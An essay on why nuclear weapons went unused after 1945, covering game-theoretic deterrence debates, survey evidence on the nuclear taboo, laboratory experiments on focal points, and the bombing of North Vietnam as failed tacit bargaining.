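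### A failed prediction

Von Neumann assumed that players are rational and self-regarding, meaning that they prefer more material goods to less and life to death. Field argues that war was the only prediction consistent with these assumptions, so its absence shows that they are false. He thinks the threat to retaliate is as hard to justify on these assumptions as the decision to wait. In his example, an American submarine commander learns that New York, Chicago and Los Angeles have been destroyed and is ordered to fire on Soviet cities. Firing would kill thirty million people and bring nobody back. A rational Soviet planner who believed that Americans were rational would foresee that the commander had no reason to fire, and would not be deterred.

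Field concludes that deterrence worked because people are reluctant to attack without provocation and prone to take revenge even when they gain nothing by it. He suspects that both tendencies are partly biological.

The political scientist Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that the fault lies in the game Field chose. He doubts that von Neumann had a prisoner's dilemma in mind. The book Field relies on for this claim says it is unlikely that anyone around 1950 explicitly saw the conflict that way, and that von Neumann more plausibly saw it as a game of pure conflict. Zagare also points out that players in the standard prisoner's dilemma choose simultaneously, so neither moves first and neither can retaliate.

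He therefore keeps the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but lets a country that has been attacked decide whether to hit back. To exclude empty threats, he requires each player's plan to be rational at every point in the game, including points that nobody expects to reach. Two equilibria meet this requirement. In one, both countries attack immediately. In the other, neither attacks, and both are ready to retaliate. Retaliation is rational because, in a prisoner's dilemma, losing without fighting back is worse than mutual destruction.

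Field's submarine commander ranks the outcomes differently, because for him retaliation gains nothing and only adds to the dead. If both countries think mutual destruction is the worst outcome, they are in the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Whoever moves first in chicken wins, because a rational opponent then gives way. Zagare thinks that von Neumann was probably using this game, if he was using any, and that Field took the payoffs from one game and the behaviour from the other.

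The reply is logically valid. A prediction derived from one set of payoffs can fail without discrediting the method, and Field had acknowledged that one could avoid his conclusion by denying that the confrontation was a prisoner's dilemma. But Zagare's model, like Myerson's table, is consistent with both the use and the non-use of nuclear weapons, and he notes that peace can be rational under some conditions without being robust or almost certain. The model also does not explain why the commander would fire. It assumes that a ruined country would rather retaliate than not, and no leader has ever been in a position to show whether that is true.

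### Wanting peace and attacking anyway

Von Neumann's argument applies only if a country would profit from a surprise attack. In 1960 Schelling described how two countries could go to war even if both preferred peace to a successful surprise attack, because of what he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his game of the householder and the burglar, if peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise attack 0.5, the danger begins when either side's probability of attacking for no good reason exceeds one half.

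Above that threshold, his argument connects with von Neumann's. If the probability is 0.8 for both sides, mutual restraint is worth only 0.04 to each, because it so often fails, and simultaneous attack is worth nothing. Yet each side does better by attacking, whatever the other chooses, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides still want peace most, but an observer who saw only the final table could easily conclude that they had wanted to conquer each other.

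Schelling found that a country can gain by being less able to surprise its enemy. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the other side will attack senselessly. Holding back is then worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so even a calm country attacks, and its enemy, expecting this, attacks too. If the calm country could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth nothing, so it would wait. Its enemy would know that and could wait too. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

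By 1961 the United States had far more missiles than the Soviet Union, and its planners were interested in using them to destroy Soviet missiles on the ground. Schelling was among those who argued, against the usual military instinct, that making Soviet forces more vulnerable could make the United States less safe, because a government that expects to lose its weapons has more reason to fire them early.

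In another version of the burglar story, fear does feed on itself. Schelling wrote that if each man shoots out of nervousness, and is more nervous the more nervous the other looks, a simple pair of simultaneous differential equations describes the result. Richardson's equations have the same form. Schelling explains that this model can produce a spiral, which his first model could not, because the people in it respond to fear without deciding anything. Richardson said much the same of his own equations.

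### A limit that differs in kind

Fear of retaliation explains a good deal about why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons against each other, but much less about why nuclear states did not use them against countries that had none. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them. In his lecture, Schelling separated these cases from the superpower confrontation, where he thought the prospect of retaliation had been reason enough not to use them.

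Schelling explained the non-use of nuclear weapons partly through tacit bargaining, in which enemies who cannot negotiate settle on an obvious limit, such as a river where an army stops. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he applied this reasoning to poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use against each other. Both sides can understand a rule of "no gas" without talking, but if they allow some gas, they have to agree on how much, where, and in what circumstances, which enemies at war have no way to negotiate. Limits on nuclear weapons raise the same problem. A limit of five kilotons is no more obvious than six, so a government that fires a six-kiloton weapon can say that it has hardly changed anything, and the next government to fire a slightly larger one can say the same. Only a limit of zero avoids this problem, because any use clearly breaks it.

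The Korean War had several limits of this all-or-nothing kind. American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so their raids counted as starting in Korea. The Chinese and North Koreans did not bomb American bases in Japan or American ships at sea. Schelling remarks that if General MacArthur had conquered all of North Korea, even he could not have claimed that going "just a little bit" into China would hardly matter.

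The use of nuclear weapons was also discussed during the Korean War. Early in the war, the Americans and South Koreans retreated to a small area around the port of Pusan and seemed in danger of being unable to hold it or evacuate. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, later flew to Washington to beg President Truman not to use the bomb. Schelling did not recall the American government or public worrying much about setting a precedent. The tradition of not using nuclear weapons cannot explain the restraint in Korea, because that restraint helped to start it.

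By 1953 the tradition of not using nuclear weapons was strong enough to frustrate some US officials. That year the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that it should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, and in October he wanted to "remove the taboo" on their use. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. Schelling reads these statements as attempts to persuade, because a government that really regarded the weapons as ordinary would not have needed to keep saying so.

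Dulles had a reasonable point, because by the end of the 1950s some nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. It is hard to say what would be so terrible about using a small nuclear charge against a submarine far out at sea. According to Schelling, people gave two kinds of answer. Some thought that anyone who had to ask wouldn't understand. Others argued that any use would cross a bright line and start down a slippery slope, sometimes giving the example of a recovering alcoholic who wants only one drink. In the 1970s, opponents of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon designed to kill people with little damage to buildings, used the second argument. They feared that commanders would find it too tempting, and that using it would weaken the barrier to using larger nuclear weapons.

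President Johnson said in 1964 that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling took this to mean that non-use was an investment that had been growing since 1945 and that a single use would destroy. The Soviet Union seems to have made a similar investment without admitting it. In the 1960s its official position was that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war.

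Field objects to calling the line a focal point because a prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players have nothing to coordinate on. Advocates of a first strike were always ready to point out what their side would gain by breaking the rule, whereas nobody gains by going to the wrong meeting place in New York. The objection is correct if the lone user's payoff is 60. If it is 40, because allies would be appalled and other states would feel free to follow, the game has a peaceful equilibrium and a hostile one, and a focal point can help the players coordinate on one of them. This dispute therefore depends on the same payoff as the one between von Neumann and his critics. When the target cannot retaliate, the lone user's payoff may be low mainly because of the bad precedent.

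Field's criticism of Schelling's writings on limited war is harder to answer. They treated firing a few nuclear weapons as a possible way to bargain, and planning for that weakens the taboo Schelling wanted to preserve. Field also finds little evidence that Schelling influenced the nuclear policy debates of the 1950s. Dulles complained about the taboo seven years before *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared, so Schelling's theory described a restraint that already existed.

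### Moral taboo or military calculation

The word "taboo" suggests something stronger than a useful convention. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald traced American decisions about nuclear weapons from Hiroshima through Korea and Vietnam to the Gulf War of 1991. She argued that fear of retaliation could not explain these decisions, and that a moral norm had developed that made using nuclear weapons seem uncivilised. Her best evidence is that officials seriously discussed nuclear options during the Korean War but gave them very little consideration by 1991, although the weapons had become smaller and more accurate. The weakness of this kind of evidence is that officials usually had moral, political and military reasons at once, and a document that mentions all of them doesn't show which one was decisive.

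Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, looked for the taboo in public opinion with an experiment. Americans read a news story in which al-Qaeda was suspected of building a nuclear weapon in a remote laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either strike would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, assigned at random to each reader. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to work, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to work.

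A true taboo should not give way so easily to a difference in effectiveness, and Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Most of those who opposed the nuclear strike seemed to fear setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This reasoning is close to Schelling's argument and is based more on consequences than on horror.

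Sagan and Valentino later surveyed Americans using a scenario modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. The United States is at war with Iran, and the president can either continue a ground invasion that will kill about 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. More than half of the respondents preferred the bomb, and nearly half still did when the number of civilian deaths was two million. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from the Stanford research centre that hosts Sagan and Valentino's work, notes that Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they meet in press reports.

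Schwartz (2024) traces a related belief to NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that shaped American strategy in the early Cold War. It assumed that Americans would probably support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would be more likely to doubt that it was just. Survey experiments in the United States and India, summarised in Lawfare, found that people did not object more when a foreign country used the weapon. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use by another country, and support was no lower for use by an ally or partner than for use by their own government.

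None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation cannot explain restraint toward them. Tannenwald's argument depends most on a strong aversion to nuclear use in such cases, but in the surveys it was weakest there. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object, however, that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They based their own experiment on what Donald Trump was saying about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

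*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the most recent follow-up, reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that vary the Iran scenario and examine political identity, the wish to punish, and differences between men and women. It finds no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war, since much depends on context and the individual. It therefore warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would behave predictably or avoid nuclear use.

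Surveys of the public give little direct evidence about the few people who would order a nuclear strike. Some evidence about them comes from September 1961, when Schelling ran war games at Camp David for officials and strategists including Kaysen, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger. Field recounts that neither team would use nuclear weapons, however hard Schelling provoked them. Kaysen's real plan for a first strike was circulating in the same weeks. These were only games with a handful of players, but the players were much closer to the decision than survey respondents, and far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

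### What one history can show

All of these explanations are consistent with what happened, and more than eighty years without nuclear war give less information than one might expect. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of nuclear use was the same in every year from 1946 to 2026. At 10 per cent a year, a milder forecast than Snow's, the chance of avoiding it for all 81 years would have been about one in 5,000, so Snow and von Neumann were almost certainly wrong about how likely war was. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would have been 92 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Over the next century, however, nuclear use would be more likely than not at 1 per cent a year and quite unlikely at 0.1 per cent.

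The record is even less informative about causes, because the tradition of non-use became stronger in the same decades in which the arsenals became harder to destroy. Wars against countries without nuclear weapons help somewhat to separate the two causes, but China and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed Soviet ally, so even in those wars an American president had reason to think about Soviet retaliation.

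Separating the explanations requires knowing what would have happened if someone had used nuclear weapons after 1945. Schelling asked whether Nixon would still have been impressed in 1970 by the long period without nuclear use if Truman had used the weapons against the Chinese in Korea, and whether the Israelis would have resisted the temptation to use them in 1973 if Nixon had used them in Vietnam. His answer was "that we do not know". One use might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, or it might have shown that the weapons were effective and not so special after all.

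The explanations have different policy implications. If the threat of retaliation prevented nuclear use, a government should maintain its nuclear-armed submarines. If the convention against use did, it should also avoid anything that makes nuclear explosions seem normal. Schelling thought this was the most powerful argument for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the US Senate had rejected in 1999. The treaty covers only testing, but he thought ratification by nearly 200 nations would have strengthened the convention against use. He had never heard anyone on either side of the debate make that argument.

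## Experiments on focal points

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested whether people can find a conspicuous line, mostly in experiments with students and small sums of money. It is much harder to test whether such a line held anyone back during the Cold War, because those events can't be repeated.

### Schelling's questionnaire

Schelling put the New York question to about forty people as one of a series of puzzles, which they would win if their answers matched. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked to tick one square in a four-by-four grid, 24 of 41 ticked the top left corner, and all but three of the rest chose a square on the same diagonal. Two people picked at random from this group would have matched on heads or tails about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had guessed at random.

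Schelling then changed the prizes so that the players' interests differed. In the new coin question, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads, so most Bs gave up the better prize for a match. Schelling noted that the players did substantially better than chance. An A and a B drawn at random from these players would have matched 58 per cent of the time, above one half but well below 75 per cent.

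Conflicting interests disrupted coordination less when the clue was stronger. Two people could share $100 if their claims added up to no more than that, and 36 of 40 claimed exactly $50. In another puzzle, two commanders each drew a line on a map for their troops to occupy, and the troops would fight unless the lines coincided. About six in ten on each side drew the line along the river. Among those who drew it elsewhere, 55 of the 56 possible pairings did not match.

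One puzzle also showed how easily a clue can lose its influence. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them, and each wrote down a share without consulting the other. Twelve of 16 divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people on both sides split the tax equally instead. He concluded that much of the skill in bargaining lies in framing the problem before the talks begin, for example by deciding which figures a committee will see.

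### Picking and matching

People might match because they reason about each other, or simply because the same things come to everyone's mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated these explanations by comparing people who could give any answer with people who were trying to match a partner. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), many of those who were free to name any year or any English city gave their birth year or home town. Most of those who would earn money for matching an anonymous partner gave 1990, the year of the experiment, and London.

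A person's own birth year comes to mind easily but is a bad answer for matching a stranger, and most people saw this. Researchers now distinguish primary salience, how much an option attracts people who are just picking, from secondary salience, how much it attracts people who expect others to just pick. The 2022 review chapter *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes the early findings as widely replicated and extended in games where both players want the same thing.

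### A difference of ten cents

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that a small conflict of interest could stop players from using an obvious label, although people after Schelling had often assumed it would not. In an unpaid pilot in Chicago, people chose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When a match at either building was worth 100 to both players, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower. When each player got 101 for a match at one building and 100 at the other, and the two preferred different buildings, about 60 per cent chose the Sears Tower. With 110 in place of 101, only about half did.

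The paid version used the labels X and Y, and X stands out more. Players who failed to match got nothing. Except in the game with equal payoffs, player 1 earned more if both chose Y, and player 2 earned more if both chose X.

| Payoffs for a match | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance that a random pair matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
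| $6 and $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players matched less than half the time, which is worse than if they had tossed coins. Each could expect to earn about $1.90, compared with about $3.20 when the payoffs were equal. Most players in the ten-cent game chose the label the other person preferred, so they often failed to match. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the label they preferred themselves. This is the strongest laboratory evidence against relying on focal points, because rivals seldom gain exactly equally from a limit on weapons or AI.

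### Levels of reasoning, or reasoning as a team

*Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* (Crawford, 2008) explains the reversal with a theory in which people reason to different depths. A level-0 player acts on instinct. A level-1 player expects others to be at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player expects others to be at level 1, and so on. Most people seem to be at level 1 or 2. Hardly anyone is at level 0, which mainly describes what level-1 players imagine about others.

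Suppose level-1 players think that an instinctive person chooses the label that pays them more 52 per cent of the time. Player 1 then expects player 2 to choose X with probability 0.52. In the ten-cent game, choosing X is worth 0.52 × $5, or $2.60, and choosing Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or $2.45, so player 1 chooses X, the label that pays player 2 more. If the better payoff is $6, Y is worth $2.88, so player 1 chooses Y. Level-2 players do the opposite in each case. If 70 per cent of players are at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, then 70 per cent of player 1s and 30 per cent of player 2s should choose X in the ten-cent game. The actual figures were 78 and 28 per cent.

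The model fits the results well, but it produces the reversal only if the instinctive share is between 50.5 and 54.5 per cent, a range taken from those same results. It also predicts that everyone will choose X when the payoffs are equal, but about a quarter of the players did not. Its assumption about levels has independent support from another experiment that Crawford describes, in which 88 people played 16 guessing games. Each way of reasoning led to a different series of numbers, and 43 people gave exactly the numbers for one way of reasoning in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, and 8 gave the equilibrium answers.

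In the rival theory, team reasoning, each player asks which rule would be best for both if both followed it, and then follows that rule. In the ten-cent game the obvious rule is to choose X, since only the label distinguishes the two ways of matching and ten cents is little to give up for $5. Most pairs did not both choose X, so the simplest version of team reasoning predicts play in this game poorly.

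Team reasoning explains people's choices better when the easiest option to agree on is one that few people would pick for its own sake. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes an experiment that Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden published in 2010. Dutch participants saw a list of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, in which only Mannheim is not a capital. Only 17 per cent named Mannheim when they were guessing what somebody else had picked, but 44 per cent chose it when they were trying to match. English participants saw Calais with Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was the only non-capital, but 61 per cent chose Paris when they were trying to match, and Paris was also the most common guess.

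Bardsley and colleagues thought this showed skill, because each group had found a way of reasoning that worked. But the groups had different lists, so it is unclear how much of the contrast came from the country and how much from the fame of Paris.

In experiments with students in San Diego, Gneezy and Rottenstreich varied how famous the options were. Each student received three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city, and shuffled them so that their order could not serve as a clue. Students in one group won $5 if they chose the same card as a partner. A second group guessed which card somebody had picked freely, and a third tried to identify the card that differed from the other two. The table shows how many chose the Chinese city.

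| Cards | Guessing another's pick | Trying to match | Identifying the different card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% |

Nearly everyone could see that the city was the odd one out. When all three names were obscure, students used this to match, and two students chosen at random would have agreed 47 per cent of the time. When two of the names were Washington and Lincoln, the rate fell to about a third, the same as for random choice, whichever city was with them. Famous names seem to distract people from a solution they could easily find if told to look for it.

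So neither theory covers every case. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden similarly concluded in 2017 that people use two distinct modes of reasoning, and that the properties of the game influence which one they use. This is plausible, but it makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster has to know which mode people will use in a given situation.

### Bargaining over discs

Schelling thought that focal points also matter when people can talk, since negotiators still have to settle on one of many deals that both would accept. Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui tested this in 2014 with a game in which two players had 90 seconds to divide up discs worth different sums of money by claiming them on a screen. If both were claiming the same disc when time ran out, neither got anything. Some discs were nearer to one player's base, which made no difference under the rules.

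In many pairs, both players held out for the most valuable disc until one gave way just before the deadline. But in one unbalanced layout, the player with the better discs nearby earned a modest 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches.

*Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, 2019) reports an experiment on whether players rely more on focal cues when they cannot see how unequal the outcome is. Players who knew only their own payoffs could not use them to coordinate but did not ignore them either, and the cues helped little. The cues helped more when nobody had exact information about payoffs, though still less than when there was no conflict of interest.

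The latest evidence favours team reasoning more than the ten-cent game did. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, found that players who could not communicate were significantly more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones. But players favoured by the layout sometimes declined the advantage. Schelling worried that the disadvantaged side might not accept a lopsided focal point, and it now appears the favoured side may hesitate too.

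All of these players were bargaining over a few dollars, and the only evidence for high stakes comes from interpretations of history. Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that the United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962, because they had tacitly agreed to give way in each other's spheres of influence. But each country also had the stronger conventional forces close to home, which could explain both decisions without a focal point.

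Schelling took examples from ordinary diplomacy. Countries proposed many formulas for sharing the cost of the United Nations relief agency UNRRA, and settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. After the Second World War, several Middle Eastern oil agreements quickly converged on a 50–50 split of the royalties. Both outcomes are round numbers, which suggests they may have been focal points. But Schelling admitted that 1 per cent was also what the United States wanted, and he chose the examples after he knew how the negotiations had ended.

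### Predicting the answer beforehand

Experimenters can avoid this kind of hindsight by choosing the clue before anyone plays. Isoni and colleagues placed the discs before measuring who earned more. Crawford and colleagues decided beforehand that X was the more conspicuous label, and most players chose it when the payoffs were equal.

Some predictions made this way have failed. In one of Schelling's puzzles, people won if they voted for the candidate who got a majority on a second ballot. Robinson had led Jones by 29 votes to 28 on the first ballot and got 20 of 22 votes on the second. In another version, Schelling gave both candidates 28 first-ballot votes to show that a tie makes coordination difficult, but 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

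The card experiment suggests asking one group of people what they think others will pick and using their answers to forecast a second group's attempts to match. For Shanghai and the two obscure presidents, 76 per cent of the first group guessed the city and 74 per cent of the second group chose it. The forecast was six percentage points too low for Tianjin next to the famous presidents, 13 too high for Shanghai next to them, and 18 too low when every name was obscure. The method is rough, but anyone can check its forecasts against the results.

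Formal theories of salience can be tested the same way. In a game of hide-and-seek, one player hides a prize in one of four boxes marked A, B, A and A, and the other opens one. In equilibrium each box gets a quarter of the choices, whatever its label, but 37 per cent of hiders and 46 per cent of seekers chose the third box, the least conspicuous one. Crawford reports that a model of levels of reasoning, fitted to one version of the game and used to predict the others, beat the alternatives in 20 of 30 comparisons, with an average squared error 18 per cent lower, an advantage he calls modest.

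Each of these forecasts depends on knowing the players. Gneezy and Rottenstreich could rely on students in San Diego to find Lincoln and Shanghai familiar and Pierce and Tianjin obscure, but students in Tianjin would presumably have sorted the same cards differently.

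## The bombing of North Vietnam as tacit bargaining

The Americans who planned the bombing of North Vietnam in 1964 and 1965 knew much less about their opponents than Gneezy and Rottenstreich knew about their students. Communist North Vietnam supported the Viet Cong, the insurgents fighting the American-backed government of South Vietnam. American officials wanted to end that support, so they decided to bomb the North lightly at first and then more heavily, hoping its leaders would see how much worse the bombing could get and what they had to do to stop it.

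The bombing of North Vietnam was an attempt at tacit bargaining, and it failed. Because the plan closely resembled Schelling's theory, its failure is probably the strongest evidence against his way of reasoning.

### Force as communication

Schelling set out the theory in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, which takes something from an enemy, from coercion, which makes the enemy hand it over. An air force that destroys a bridge to stop trucks from crossing it is using brute force. If it destroys the bridge to make the enemy's leaders worry about their other bridges, it is trying to coerce them. Schelling wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", and that it works only if the victims can see the harm coming and avoid it by giving way.

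A coercer should therefore hold most of the harm in reserve, since leaders who have already lost everything have no reason to comply. It may also have to go slowly, because a government needs time to change its policy and find a way to comply without looking too submissive. In Schelling's ideal case, the threatened action does little harm if the adversary complies and great harm otherwise. The side that started the action cannot call it off, but it stops automatically once the adversary complies, and the adversary understands all this.

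One of his examples was an American bombing raid in August 1964. After reports that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, President Johnson sent aircraft to bomb the boats and their bases. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), Daniel Ellsberg, a former student of Schelling's who was working in the Pentagon at the time of the raid, quoted Schelling's praise that "the deeds were articulate". *The Big Fist*, Delmar's review of the book, quotes Schelling's view that the North Vietnamese and Chinese would receive the message "with high fidelity".

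But the second attack on the destroyers probably never happened, and the first was probably a response to secret raids on the North's coast that the United States had helped to organise. From Hanoi's point of view, the Americans were retaliating partly for an attack that had not happened, and their account left out the raids.

### McNaughton and the question of influence

The main link between Schelling and the bombing was his friend John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor. They had met while administering the Marshall Plan in Paris. When the Pentagon offered Schelling a job as an arms control deputy, he declined and recommended McNaughton, who became an assistant secretary of defence and one of McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam.

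The journalist Fred Kaplan described a conversation between Schelling and McNaughton in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). As Sent (2006) retells it in *Some Like it Cold*, McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of bombing would make the North Vietnamese pick up the right signals. They had to work out what the United States should demand and how it would recognise compliance. After more than an hour they had no plausible answer, but Schelling thought the bombing should last no more than a few weeks.

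Kaplan concluded that Schelling "was stumped" by a real war. That is harsh, because this may have been the most useful result the theory produced. By Schelling's own reasoning, coercion can't work if nobody can say what the other side must do or tell whether it has done it, but the bombing went ahead anyway.

In a 2005 article, which the History News Network excerpted as *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, Kaplan made the stronger claim that Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's concept in early 1964. The planning papers do sound like Schelling. The administration chose an option that McNaughton labeled "progressive squeeze-and-talk", which combined a rising series of military moves with communications with Hanoi.

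Ellsberg doubted that officials had consciously applied the theory. Two influential advisers, Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, had proposed coercive bombing as early as 1961, and Ellsberg thought Schelling was putting into general form what people in those circles already believed. Officials also had in mind the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when McNamara had favoured a blockade because it applied limited pressure that he could increase. The idea was not Schelling's alone. According to another article on the History News Network, Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) had recommended fighting in phases, with a pause after each to assess the chances of a settlement.

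Schelling wrote in 2000 that McNaughton was the only friend in government who had asked him for advice on Vietnam, and that he did not know whether his writing had influenced the policy. There is evidence of a friendship, a conversation and a shared vocabulary, but not that Johnson would have decided differently if Schelling had never moved from trade economics to strategy. Schelling's influence matters less than it seems for judging his reasoning because, as Ellsberg argued, the bombing was a fair test of the theory even if officials had arrived at the same ideas independently.

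### Rolling Thunder

On 7 February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and Johnson ordered air strikes on the North in reprisal. Six days later he approved a continuing bombing programme, which the military called Operation Rolling Thunder. A coup attempt in South Vietnam and then bad weather delayed it until 2 March, when 104 American aircraft bombed an ammunition depot and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a naval base.

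The bombing lasted until 31 October 1968. Clodfelter (2015) estimates that Rolling Thunder and the later Linebacker campaigns together dropped a million tons of bombs on North Vietnam.

Ellsberg later gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. The volume *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* records a hope that quite modest bombing would be enough. Instead the bombing seemed to "stiffen rather than soften Hanoi's backbone". By July 1965, according to another volume, McNaughton thought that the situation in the South had worsened in each of the past two years. In 1967 he supported McNamara's efforts to reduce the bombing.

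The first problem was that the American demand was vague. In the Cuban crisis, the United States had wanted the Soviet Union to remove its missiles, which American aircraft could photograph. In Vietnam, officials discussed aims among themselves such as the withdrawal of North Vietnamese personnel from the South and an end to radio contact with the Viet Cong, but Ellsberg writes that in 1964 and 1965 they never gave Hanoi precise demands, even in private. Advisers disagreed about how much to ask for, and some did not want to commit to terms they might later soften. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that Hanoi must "stop doing what it is doing against its neighbors".

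Schelling's argument about poison gas explains why the North's help for the insurgency was so hard to bargain over. "No missiles" is an all-or-nothing limit like "no gas", but help for an insurgency comes in degrees. If the North had sent half as many men south, American officials might not have noticed, and North Vietnamese leaders could not have known whether half was enough. Where the American terms were clear, accepting them would have ended the bombing but lost North Vietnam the war. The Pentagon Papers compare these terms to a "cease and desist" order and say that to Hanoi they amounted to a demand for surrender.

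American officials also sent conflicting signals. In 1964 Johnson ran against Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombing, and presented himself as the candidate who would avoid a larger war. He did not retaliate when the Viet Cong attacked the Bien Hoa air base and an American officers' quarters in Saigon. In early 1965 his administration chose its public wording so that the shift from single reprisals to a sustained campaign would happen "as gradually and imperceptibly as possible". It is hard to signal a change of policy clearly to an enemy while hiding it from voters.

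Johnson's advisers did not agree on what they were trying to communicate, or to whom. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, mainly wanted to raise morale in the South, while Taylor, by then the ambassador there, wanted to make the North end its intervention. In March Taylor complained that long gaps between the raids and the fuss over diplomatic feelers were weakening the signal. In late April the administration began telling the public that the bombing was meant to cut supply routes.

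Even a clear signal would have reached a North Vietnamese government with its own factions. *Schelling* (2005), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that critics exaggerate Schelling's part in the war, but still faults him for assuming that both sides understand messages sent by force in much the same way. Bombing can strengthen hard-liners in the country it is supposed to persuade.

Ellsberg's explanation is more uncomfortable for Washington, because he thought North Vietnam's leaders understood the Americans rather well. They doubted that the United States would keep up extreme bombing or sustain the ground war indefinitely, and they regarded the struggle in the South as vital. He saw essentially no chance that they would yield to the kind of bombing the United States carried out.

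Officials had tried to hold harm in reserve. At a conference in Honolulu in April 1965, they agreed not to "kill the hostage" by destroying the most valuable targets around Hanoi. But North Vietnam had little industry to threaten. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation ROLLING THUNDER Begins the Sustained Bombing of North Vietnam* reports an estimate that, by April 1967, American aircraft had destroyed or disabled 85 per cent of the country's petroleum storage and 70 per cent of its power generation. North Vietnam's leaders had lost much of what the Americans could threaten, but they had not conceded.

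### The pauses

If bombing sends a signal, stopping it should send one too. Johnson halted the raids on 13 May 1965. He said privately that the purpose was to clear a path towards peace or towards "increased military action", depending on how the communists reacted. Rusk explained the pause to the Soviet ambassador and gave him a stern written statement. In Moscow, the North Vietnamese ambassador refused to receive the American message and the Soviet foreign ministry refused to pass it on. The Americans sent a note to the North Vietnamese embassy, which returned it, apparently unopened.

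Hanoi denounced the pause as a trick, and the bombing resumed on 18 May. A few hours later, a North Vietnamese official in Paris seemed to hint at a softer position, but further contacts did not establish whether he had meant it. Rusk compared the pause to a telephone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. In *When Narratives Clash*, Cooper cites Townsend Hoopes, then a Defense Department official, who observed that Rusk had not explained why the Americans didn't let the phone ring longer.

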